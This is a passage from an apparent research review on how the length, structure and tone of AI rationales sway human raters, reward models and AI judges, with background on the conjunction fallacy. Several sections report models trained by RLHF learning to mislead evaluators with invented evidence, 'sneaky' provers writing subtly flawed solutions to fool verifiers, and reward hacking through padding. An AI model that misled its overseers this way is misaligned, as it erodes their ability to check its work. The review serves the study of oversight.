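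The model's answers were the same at all three lengths, so its accuracy was too, and can't justify the extra confidence. The experiment doesn't show that length itself was responsible, though, because the longer explanations also gave more reasons. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the model correctly answered velocity. One short explanation supported this with the false claim that collisions conserve velocity (they conserve momentum). The corresponding long explanation used the facts that the carts move together and that their different masses rule out some of the other options. A reader who knew some physics would have good reason to find the long version more convincing.

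### Whether a medium length is best

A smaller study, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that more text doesn't always make people more accepting. The researchers asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's responses to 15 questions from a critical thinking test. Participants judged each response's reasoning and conclusion together. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had put an error in the conclusion but left the reasoning before it intact.

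The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by length. From their estimates of how often participants judged correctly, one can work out how often they accepted each kind of response:

| Length | Right responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 75.5% | −4.0 |
| Medium | 81.1% | 45.8% | 35.3 |
| Long | 79.5% | 69.3% | 10.2 |

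The medium responses look much better, but the three groups had only seven wrong responses in total, or two to three each on average, so a single obvious error could account for much of the advantage. The 95% confidence intervals for catching a wrong response are also wide, at 36% to 71% for medium responses and 17% to 49% for long ones. And because Friedman and colleagues didn't write several versions of each response, the apparent effect of length may come from some other difference between the questions.

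The results don't necessarily conflict with those of Steyvers and colleagues. The smaller study's median response had 70 words, so many of the explanations that Steyvers and colleagues called long would have counted as medium in the smaller study. Both studies are poor guides to reasoning traces thousands of words long.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models in several languages, also found that extra length helps only up to a point. Human evaluators slightly favoured the longer of two responses. This preference grew with the difference in length but weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. The researchers suspected that the longest responses contained gibberish. If so, the preference weakened because the writing was worse, not because of length itself.

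### Missing, contradictory and invented steps

A rationale's flaws matter as well as its size. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants an image and a description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning had no known flaw. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail.

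Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When there was no error, 15.5% of participants still reported one. A missing step raised that rate by only 24 points, compared with 54 for a contradiction and 51 for an invented detail. Readers can point to a contradiction, but they can notice a missing step only by working out what the argument needs.

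Removing a step from an argument can't lower the chance that all the remaining statements are true, but it may leave the conclusion unsupported. A rater who checks only whether each sentence is true could therefore miss this flaw. But a gap isn't always a flaw, since writers often leave out steps that readers can supply. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention.

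Participants who missed an error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, almost the same as for reasoning with no flaw. Those who reported an error gave 3.30 and 1.99. This suggests that people rely less on a model when they notice a mistake, but the comparison isn't experimental. Someone who disliked the moral verdict may have looked harder for an error, or reported the disagreement itself as an error.

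Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models. An AI judge found them in roughly 56% to 68% of the chains. The exact rate is uncertain because, in further tests, the number of missing steps a judge reported depended heavily on how the prompt described the task.

### Confident and cautious wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning, using words such as "might" and "possibly" in one version and "definitely" and "clear" in another. Participants reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was cautious, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

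Confident wording seems to have discouraged people from reporting errors. The percentages evidently include reasoning with no flaw, because people reported an error in about 58% of the flawed cases. Some of the drop may therefore be fewer false alarms. But Park and colleagues find the largest effect for missing steps, which suggests that people also missed more real flaws.

Tone affected participants' confidence much more clearly in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where each explanation began with a statement that the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of its answer. That is a direct claim about the answer, whereas "definitely" in the middle of an argument is easy to overlook. Participants judging moral arguments may also have had opinions of their own that the model's tone couldn't change, while few of those answering the multiple-choice questions knew the subject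 independently.

Steyvers and colleagues then tested whether such statements could be useful by keeping only the judgements where the stated certainty matched the model's measured confidence, such as "not sure" when confidence was low. In this subset, the calibration gap and the discrimination gap were both smaller than with ordinary explanations. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. A rater who only has to flag doubtful answers would still benefit. However, this was a reanalysis of existing judgements, so it doesn't show how people would respond if a model's statements were consistently reliable.

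### Six ways to set out a solution

How a rationale is divided into steps may affect how easily people find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats with 50 participants. GPT-5 produced solutions to arithmetic problems, logic problems and questions that required combining several facts. The researchers kept 27 problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in every format, and inserted one error into some of the solutions.

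Participants had to say which step contained an error, if any. They later chose the format they preferred overall.

| Format | False alarms in correct solutions | Errors located | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
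| Series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both measures, although slightly more people preferred a plan followed by a solution. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences don't match what helps them check an answer. This is true of the plan, but less so of the series of smaller problems, which participants most often picked as the best format for locating errors. They did locate 90.5% of the errors in it, but its drawback was the false alarms.

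The false-alarm rates are too imprecise to rank the formats. Each participant judged one solution per format in this task, so each format received at most 50 judgements, split between correct and flawed solutions. Rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could be 2 people out of 26 and 5 out of 24. The difference between locating 95.5% and 57.1% of errors is harder to attribute to chance, but the formats also differed in length, wording and detail.

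The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and Lim and colleagues didn't vary the number of steps independently of the format. Their experiment therefore can't show whether a ten-step solution is more persuasive than a five-step one.

### Why a longer rationale might be more convincing

The conjunction explanation is that extra steps make a rationale fit the reader's picture of good reasoning, or raise her average impression of the steps, while she gives too little weight to the chance that one of them is wrong. This is only one possibility. A reader might take length as a sign that the model worked hard or knows the subject. She might find a fuller explanation easier to read, and mistake that ease for truth, which is the fluency explanation. She might get tired and check less carefully, or skip to the conclusion. These explanations predict different results if an experimenter varies the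 number of steps and the number of words separately:

| Explanation | More steps, same length | More words, same steps | Judged chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | More confidence if the steps fit well | No change | Falls too little as steps are added, or even rises |
| Effort or knowledge | Little change, unless readers count steps as effort | More confidence | Rises with length, because the reader trusts each step more |
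| Fluency | Less confidence if the text becomes harder to follow | More confidence only if the extra words make the text easier to follow | Rises and falls with ease of reading |
| Fatigue | Little change, unless checking more steps is tiring | More missed errors, so more confidence in flawed rationales | Too high for long, flawed rationales |
| Skipping to the conclusion | No change | No change | Close to confidence in the answer, however many steps there are |

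Some of the best evidence about adding words comes from a randomised trial of academic peer review by Goldberg and colleagues. Steyvers and colleagues cite it as evidence that people find longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the information is the same. The conjunction explanation doesn't predict this result, because the longer reviews make no additional claims. The result fits the idea that readers take length as a sign of effort. But judging a review's quality is different from estimating the probability that an answer is right.

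Fluency is difficult to rule out even in a careful experiment. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that rewriting a response to make it longer can also change its fluency or style. Researchers would therefore have to measure how easy each version is to read.

A rater who doesn't know the model can't safely treat a long rationale as a sign of knowledge, because longer rationales aren't always more likely to be right. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found that longer reasoning traces from one small model, Qwen3-4B, were more often wrong, with a correlation of −0.25 between length and correctness, because the model wrote more on problems it had difficulty solving. The relationship almost disappeared among traces that followed the same plan in more or fewer words. Length helped some other models.

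Fatigue more plausibly explains raters' judgments of long traces than of 100-word explanations. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), users described chains of thought as too long and repetitive, and several struggled to trace conclusions back to their premises. Some focused on the initial plan, others on key assumptions or on repetition that might indicate the model was having trouble. Readers who focus on some parts of a trace can easily miss errors in the rest. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, participants agreed only modestly on which step led most directly to the answer, even in solutions of about four steps.

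But fatigue doesn't explain the results of Steyvers and colleagues very well. Tired readers should become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and there was no good evidence that longer explanations made participants worse at this, though they may have been too poor at the task to get much worse.

Skipping to the conclusion can't explain those results by itself, since a reader who saw only the answer would be equally confident at every length. But a reader who skipped the reasoning could still notice its length and take it as a sign of effort. Most people also seem to read a short rationale when they know they have to look for errors, since two thirds of Park and colleagues' participants reported the contradictions and invented details. Friedman and colleagues' participants often accepted a conclusion that contradicted the reasoning above it, perhaps because they hadn't read the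 reasoning or because they trusted the conclusion more.

### Separating steps from words

No experiment on human raters seems to have varied the number of steps and the length of a model's rationale separately and also asked for the chance that every step is right. Park and colleagues and Lim and colleagues asked a similar question, since a rationale has no errors to report if every step is right. But they asked for a yes-or-no answer or the location of an error rather than a probability, and they didn't vary the number of steps. Older research on persuasion may contain closer tests.

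Researchers have already used parts of the necessary method on language models. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* uses traces that follow the same plan at different lengths. *Judging the Judges* (2026) has AI judges compare a response with a padded version of it, and a complete response with a shortened one. A judge that relies only on length should prefer the longer response both times, whereas one that relies on content should prefer it only when the extra text adds something.

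To test human raters, an experimenter could write four rationales for each answer, one for each combination of length (150 or 300 words) and number of steps (five or ten). Half the answers should be wrong, to show whether any extra confidence is justified. One group of raters would estimate the chance that the answer is right, and another the chance that every step is right.

The experimenter would have to decide what counts as an additional step. Splitting "the ball's energy is conserved, so its speed is 4 metres per second" into two sentences adds no claim, so it shouldn't change the chance that all the claims are right. Adding a claim about friction could lower that chance. People may react differently to these two changes, as they did when researchers either split a known causal link or added a new cause.

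If the ten steps make separate claims, and each is 95% likely to be right given the earlier ones, there is a 60% chance that all ten are right, compared with 77% for five. A rater who averaged the steps would say 95% in both cases. A rater who took length as a sign of effort would respond mainly to the change from 150 to 300 words. Telling some raters that the experimenter had fixed the length in advance should greatly reduce that response, but not the effect of a text being easier to read.

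An experimenter could detect fatigue and skipping by placing errors near the beginning of some rationales and near the end of others, and recording how long raters spend on each part. Tired raters should miss more of the late errors, while those who skip to the conclusion should miss both early and late errors and spend little time on the steps.

Such an experiment would need far more data than the studies with 24 or 50 people. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, each condition would need about 390 independent judgements to give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two conditions. Four kinds of rationale and two questions make eight conditions, so the total would be about 3,100 judgements. Steyvers and colleagues collected about 7,000 in their experiments on length, but these were not all independent, because each participant contributed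 40.

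## What happens when these judgements train models or are made by them

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in right and wrong answers by about the same amount. Developers use raters' judgements as training data, so if raters respond the same way, even a mild preference for longer explanations can end up affecting every answer a model writes.

### From a comparison to a reward

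A reward model gives each answer a score, R, which developers fit to raters' choices between pairs of answers with the formula

P(rater prefers answer 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one detailed and one brief answer, and both kinds are right equally often. If the raters choose the detailed answer 600 times, the reward model that best fits their choices scores detailed answers ln(600/400), or about 0.41, higher than brief ones. It then rewards detail even though detailed answers are no more likely to be right.

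*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual target for training the language model on these scores as R − λ × D, where R is the reward, D measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Ideally, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(R/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. A 60:40 preference for a detailed answer therefore multiplies its odds by 1.5^(1/λ).

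If the model starts by giving detailed answers half the time and λ is 0.2, training raises the odds of a detailed answer to 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1, so 88% of its answers are detailed. If λ is 0.1, 98% are. Even at 88%, the same raters would prefer the trained model's answers to the original's 54% of the time, although the trained model is correct no more often.

Training can also reward correctness. If raters chose right answers over wrong ones 70% of the time, and the reward model could tell them apart, training with λ at 0.2 would multiply the odds of a right answer by 69. This effect is much larger than the effect on detail, but it depends on the model sometimes finding the right answer. On a question that the model gets right once in 1,000 attempts, its success rate would rise only to about 6%. On a question it never gets right, the rate would stay at zero while the share of detailed answers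 still rose to 88%, so on the hardest questions training would mostly produce more detailed wrong answers.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops a related theory of agreement with the user. It identifies a form of rater bias that predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness.

### What reward models learn about length

Singhal and colleagues studied the process with three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical questions, and RLCD uses model-written replies intended to be good or bad. The table gives the correlations between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt.

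| Data | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of length and reward | Average length before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% |

To get the last column, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate, because few answers had similar lengths before and after. With a larger λ, which kept the lengths closer, the figure was 15%.

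The WebGPT raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues attribute this to how the reward model learned, since it never became confident about most pairs. In most of the pairs it did become confident about, raters had preferred the longer answer, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn, so it had an outsized effect on the scores.

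They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The models trained this way beat the untrained ones in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, close to the 58%, 58% and 63% from ordinary training. The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and they may have favoured longer answers themselves. Length alone didn't determine their choices, though. The longest of eight answers from an untrained model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from the models trained on length.

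Removing the imbalance from the data had mixed results. On Stack, it led to shorter answers that beat those from ordinary training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it left the reward model barely better than chance at predicting human choices.

Newer reward models don't all have the same fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a right answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184) and a padded version of the right answer (477). A reward model unaffected by padding would score the right answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the right answer was padded, but all five showed a significant difference.

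The oldest of the five reward models barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones at ordinary lengths, but did much better when the right answer was padded. It improved because it favoured longer answers and the test had no padded wrong ones. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the bias towards length, and seem to have overcorrected. A longer rationale can therefore raise or lower an answer's reward, depending on the reward model.

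Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias after training, without making the reward model less accurate. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between padded and concise answers, then removed that difference before the model calculated its score. The method worked for several simple biases, but not for the tendency to reward agreement with the user.

One of those simple biases was against expressions of doubt. When a right answer began with a statement that the writer wasn't entirely sure, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when the doubt was added. Training on such scores would make a model less likely to warn a rater when its answer was a guess.

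### Approval without correctness

A reward model's preferences matter most if they lead a language model to mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators before and after training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained the model with two reward models, one based on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own tests. The researchers rewarded this model for passing the two simplest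 tests, to imitate a hurried human check.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers with wrong answers. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

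The first two columns also suggest, as a rough estimate, that nearly all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. If correctness had stayed the same, then out of every 100 outputs evaluators would have accepted about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong ones in the three rows. They would have accepted about 5 fewer right ones in the first row, 1 more in the second and no more in the third.

Evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the others, or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators could easily notice. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one example, it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The wrong programs became harder to read but passed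 the evaluators' own tests more often.

### Whether ordinary training does this

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found serious problems with the question-answering task. During training, the program cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward models couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

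They then fixed the setup for the general reward model by giving both models the full passage, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and letting the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

The repair doesn't show that the missing text caused the original result. When Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. However, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, as it had originally, so the change of model or the added reasoning may also have mattered. The team reran only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators. About 28% of the repaired model's answers were still wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those were.

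The programming task had similar but milder problems. The training code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The evidence for this task was already weaker, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049 for the rise in their error rates.

Wen and colleagues showed that people accept more wrong answers from the models they trained, but the critique casts doubt on whether normal training produces such models. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, though their paper hadn't mentioned it. Raters do sometimes judge answers they can't check. But a developer would try not to train a model on questions it lacks the information to answer, and the repaired run suggests that a model with that information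 can earn more reward by being right.

Wen and colleagues' control experiment fits this reading. When they rewarded the model for actual correctness, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Training for solutions that people can check

Rewarding only correctness creates a different problem. It gives a model no incentive to argue for a wrong answer, but also none to write readable solutions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only the final answer. The model became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

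To keep solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models in turn. One was the prover, which wrote solutions, and the other was a much smaller verifier. Each round had three steps:

1. They trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for right solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
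3. They added the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training data for the next round.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems and contractors became better at judging its solutions. By the end, it was substantially more accurate than the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and its solutions were just as easy to judge. But it was less accurate than the model trained only on correctness, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax".

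Early sneaky solutions often had several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have one subtle flaw. GPT-4 rated separate portions of each solution, and over the rounds the average rating rose while the lowest stayed very low. A careful rater whose overall impression is roughly an average of the steps would find the later solutions more convincing, even though a single bad step still made each of them wrong. Contractors did get worse at spotting the errors, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

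The method needs problems with known answers, and the experiments covered only school mathematics. Its success also depends on the verifier's size, measured by the computing power used in its initial training. The method worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much as the prover. At a ten-thousandth the training became unstable, and a verifier that matched the prover did not become harder to fool.

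### AI judges and detail

Developers often replace human raters with AI judges, which are cheaper. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared AI judges and reward models with people. They had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more structured, more technical, more agreeable or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. Four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) then chose between the versions. For each kind of change, three people voted on each of 100 pairs.

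A model's preference for one version isn't necessarily a bias, so it has to be compared with the human votes. The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people often preferred it too, and the models disagreed with the majority vote on only about 15% of those pairs. The reward models chose the longer answer less often, 60.1% of the time, but disagreed with people much more often than they did over structure. Across all five changes, models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The AI judges differed from people most over length and vagueness. They also chose the more agreeable answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

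People's votes can't establish which answer was more accurate, so this comparison controls for what people prefer, not for correctness. The longer versions also contained some extra claims, so a preference for them could be a preference for length, detail or both. In the published example, the short answer states that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and that it lowers a stress hormone.

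The preference for vagueness is harder to explain as a preference for detail. The vague answers made many broad claims, such as that exercise "supports health", instead of a few specific ones. The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of these pairs. A judge that preferred the specific detail that best fitted the question should have chosen the specific answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may do well because they are harder to prove wrong, so raters penalize them less in the training data.

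The human choices used in training seem to have contributed to some of these preferences. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical language, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with a reward model's. Adding training examples in which the exaggerated version was marked as the worse answer reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

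### AI judges and the Linda problem

A judge that reliably applied the conjunction rule might at least avoid the error people make when they read Linda's description. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* with Jev, a model built for fast decisions that picks from a list of options and gives their probabilities without writing any text. They asked it whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group.

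Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials of the original version and incorrectly in all 500 trials of an edited one. Its reported confidence in the wrong answers was about 95%, on a scale where an even split between two options counts as zero. This means it gave the wrong answer a probability of about 97% to 98%.

These 1,000 trials involve only two questions, so they show that Jev's answers are consistent but not how often it breaks the rule. The researchers also wrote 30 other scenarios and ran 500 trials on each, which are a better guide to that. Jev was wrong in 54% of these trials. It was always right on eleven scenarios, always wrong on nine and inconsistent on the other ten. Its accuracy was 40% when the conjunction came first and 52% when it came second, and on two scenarios reversing the options changed its answers from always wrong to always right. When Tversky and Kahneman gave people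 Linda's description and two options, order had no effect.

Imperatrice and colleagues think the result raises doubts about tests that use familiar problems, but they don't claim it establishes that Jev had memorized the famous problem. The edited version may have been harder for some other reason, and memory of the original can't by itself explain why Jev was always right on eleven new scenarios.

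There is better evidence of memorization for other puzzles. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or numbers in 97 well-known puzzles to make each one trivial. One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and they can never all end up the same colour. The easy version starts with 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one and they all become maroon. Models such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on the original puzzles but tended to fail the easy versions, often by repeating steps from the original solution. Every model did better when the easy puzzles kept their logic but had a different setting, such as football fans instead of chameleons. The models could therefore solve easy problems of this kind, but the familiar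 wording led them to the wrong solution.

Jev's failure differs from failures on edited chameleon puzzles, where the right answer changes and a model goes wrong by repeating the answer it memorized. In an edited Linda problem, the single statement is still at least as probable as the conjunction, so a model that recognized the problem and repeated the original answer would be right. If memorization explains Jev's results, Jev must have failed to recognize the edited problem as a version of the original.

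Malek and colleagues tested no conjunction problems. They cite a 2024 study by Jiang and others that changed the names in such problems, added irrelevant details, and found signs that models were responding to particular words. The models Malek and colleagues tested are more than a year old, and Jev can't reason in writing before it answers, so neither study shows how a current reasoning model would do as a judge.

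### Failing a puzzle and accepting a flawed chain

A model could answer every conjunction problem correctly and still be a poor judge of reasoning. Suppose an AI judge reads a solution with a false step. It gives a 90% chance that the answer is right and an 80% chance that the answer and every step are right. These figures obey the conjunction rule, but the judge has missed the error. Another judge might find the false step and reject the solution, yet say that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Conjunction problems require comparing two statements, one of which includes the other, while finding a false step requires knowing enough mathematics or physics to see that a line doesn't follow.

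Kirchner and colleagues' experiments directly tested whether trained verifiers accept flawed chains of reasoning. Within each round of the main experiment, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as highly as the helpful prover's right ones. In a separate attack, the researchers rewarded a prover only for its score from the verifier, and counted the attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were right. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round. After the initial round, no attack on verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power succeeded within 8,000 training steps.

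An AI judge can therefore do well on ordinary solutions and still fail once another model trains against it, because training makes the errors it misses more common. Tests on planted errors can be misleading for the same reason. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Its AUC was 0.993, close to perfect, on programs from a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. But it did little better than guessing on the wrong programs that Wen and colleagues' own training had produced.

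## Asking in frequencies and comparing alternatives side by side

The faults of reward models and AI judges come partly from human ratings, so it would help if raters made fewer errors. One way to achieve this is to change the question. A frequency format asks "how many out of 100" instead of asking for a probability or a percentage. Joint evaluation has people judge a claim and a more detailed version of it side by side. Both should make it easier to notice that every case of "A and B" is also a case of A.

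### Counting the men in the health survey

Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions of their health survey problem on students with no training in statistics. In the original version, 147 students estimated what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second percentage can't be higher than the first, because everyone in the second group has had a heart attack, but 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second.

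In one new version, students also estimated the percentage of men over 55 before they judged the combination. In another, the survey covered 100 men, and students estimated how many of them were in each group. The final version combined both changes. The table shows the percentage of students who committed the fallacy.

| | Percentages | Counts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a separate estimate for men over 55 | 65% | 25% |
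| With a separate estimate for men over 55 | 31% | 11% |

Students who have just estimated both groups are more likely to see that the question is about their overlap. According to Tversky and Kahneman, counting encourages people to think of individual cases, which makes it easier to see that one group includes the other. Counting doesn't make the arithmetic easier, since a percentage is already a number out of 100.

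The two changes seem to help independently. The extra estimate cut the error rate to 48% of its original level, and counting cut it to 38%. If these effects multiplied, using both would give an error rate of about 12%, close to the 11% observed. The extra estimate also helped about as much as a course in statistics. Among 62 advanced Stanford undergraduates who had taken at least one statistics course, 28% made the error with percentages.

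### Why Linda is harder

Tversky and Kahneman had less success reducing the error in the Linda problem. When they spelled out a valid and an invalid argument, 65% of students preferred the invalid one. When students were asked to bet, 56% still chose the conjunction, and 36% of graduate students trained in statistics still rated it as more probable.

Spelling out the argument worked much better with the mostly green die. Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 Stanford students which of two arguments about the sequences RGRRR and GRGRRR was correct. The first was that the shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does, so a bet on the shorter can win when a bet on the longer loses, but never the reverse. The second was that the longer sequence has a more typical proportion of green. Most of the students (76%) chose the first argument, which is valid, although most people in the original experiment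 had bet on the longer sequence.

Tversky and Kahneman think that combining a game of chance with a bet leads people to ask when each option would pay. They also suggest that people find the conjunction rule easier to apply to groups, such as men who have had heart attacks, than to the characteristics of one person. If so, replacing Linda with a group of women like her should help people apply the rule.

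### Turning Linda into a group

Fiedler (1988), in *The dependence of the conjunction fallacy on subtle linguistic factors*, tested this with the Linda problem and six others. Hertwig and Gigerenzer report that an average of 73% of answers broke the conjunction rule when people judged probabilities, but only 23% did when they judged frequencies. A second experiment with five problems gave almost the same rates, 70% and 25%. Asking about 168 people worked as well as asking about 100.

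Hertwig and Gigerenzer then asked about 200 women in an opinion poll who all fitted Linda's description. Participants estimated how many were bank tellers, how many were active feminists and how many were both. None of 20 students in Munich broke the rule. To find out why counting helped, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave several versions to students in Salzburg:

| Version | Broke the rule |
|---|---|
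| Rank statements about Linda by probability | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Estimate probabilities for Linda, picked at random from the 200 women | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Estimate how many of the 200 women fit each statement | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| Same, but describe Linda first and then 200 women like her | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Same, but don't say how many women there are | 4 of 25 (16%) |

The last two rows suggest that neither the size of the group nor describing the group from the start is essential. Hertwig and Gigerenzer conclude that the word "frequency" is mainly responsible for the drop in violations because, unlike "probability", it has few meanings other than the mathematical one. When the Munich students explained "frequency" in their own words, 54 of their 55 paraphrases were mathematical. In other studies that Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite, estimating instead of ranking also reduced violations, by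 about 30 percentage points.

The ambiguity of "probability" can't be the whole explanation, though. The health survey asked what percentage of the men had had heart attacks, which has a clear mathematical meaning, and 65% of students still made the error. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also changed more than the word. The version with a 67% error rate asked about Linda, while the versions with low rates asked about a group of women.

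Another explanation is that counts help people see that one set is inside another. Neace and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?*, call this the nested-sets hypothesis and associate it with *Frequency illusions and other fallacies* (Sloman, Over and colleagues, 2003). If it is right, a probability question that makes the sets equally clear should work as well as a count. Neace and colleagues found that either format could reduce errors, and that the advantage of frequencies depended on the question referring to a group. This fits the health survey, but it doesn't explain why two thirds of the Salzburg students still broke the rule when the question drew Linda from a group of 200.

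### Kahneman and Hertwig test their disagreement

In all these experiments, the same person judged the conjunction and its parts. In 1996, Kahneman and Tversky asked for estimates of how many women like Linda were "bank tellers" or "bank tellers and active feminists". Most people who estimated both groups obeyed the rule, so counting largely prevented the conjunction fallacy. But the conjunction error remained when separate people estimated each group, with a higher average for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers".

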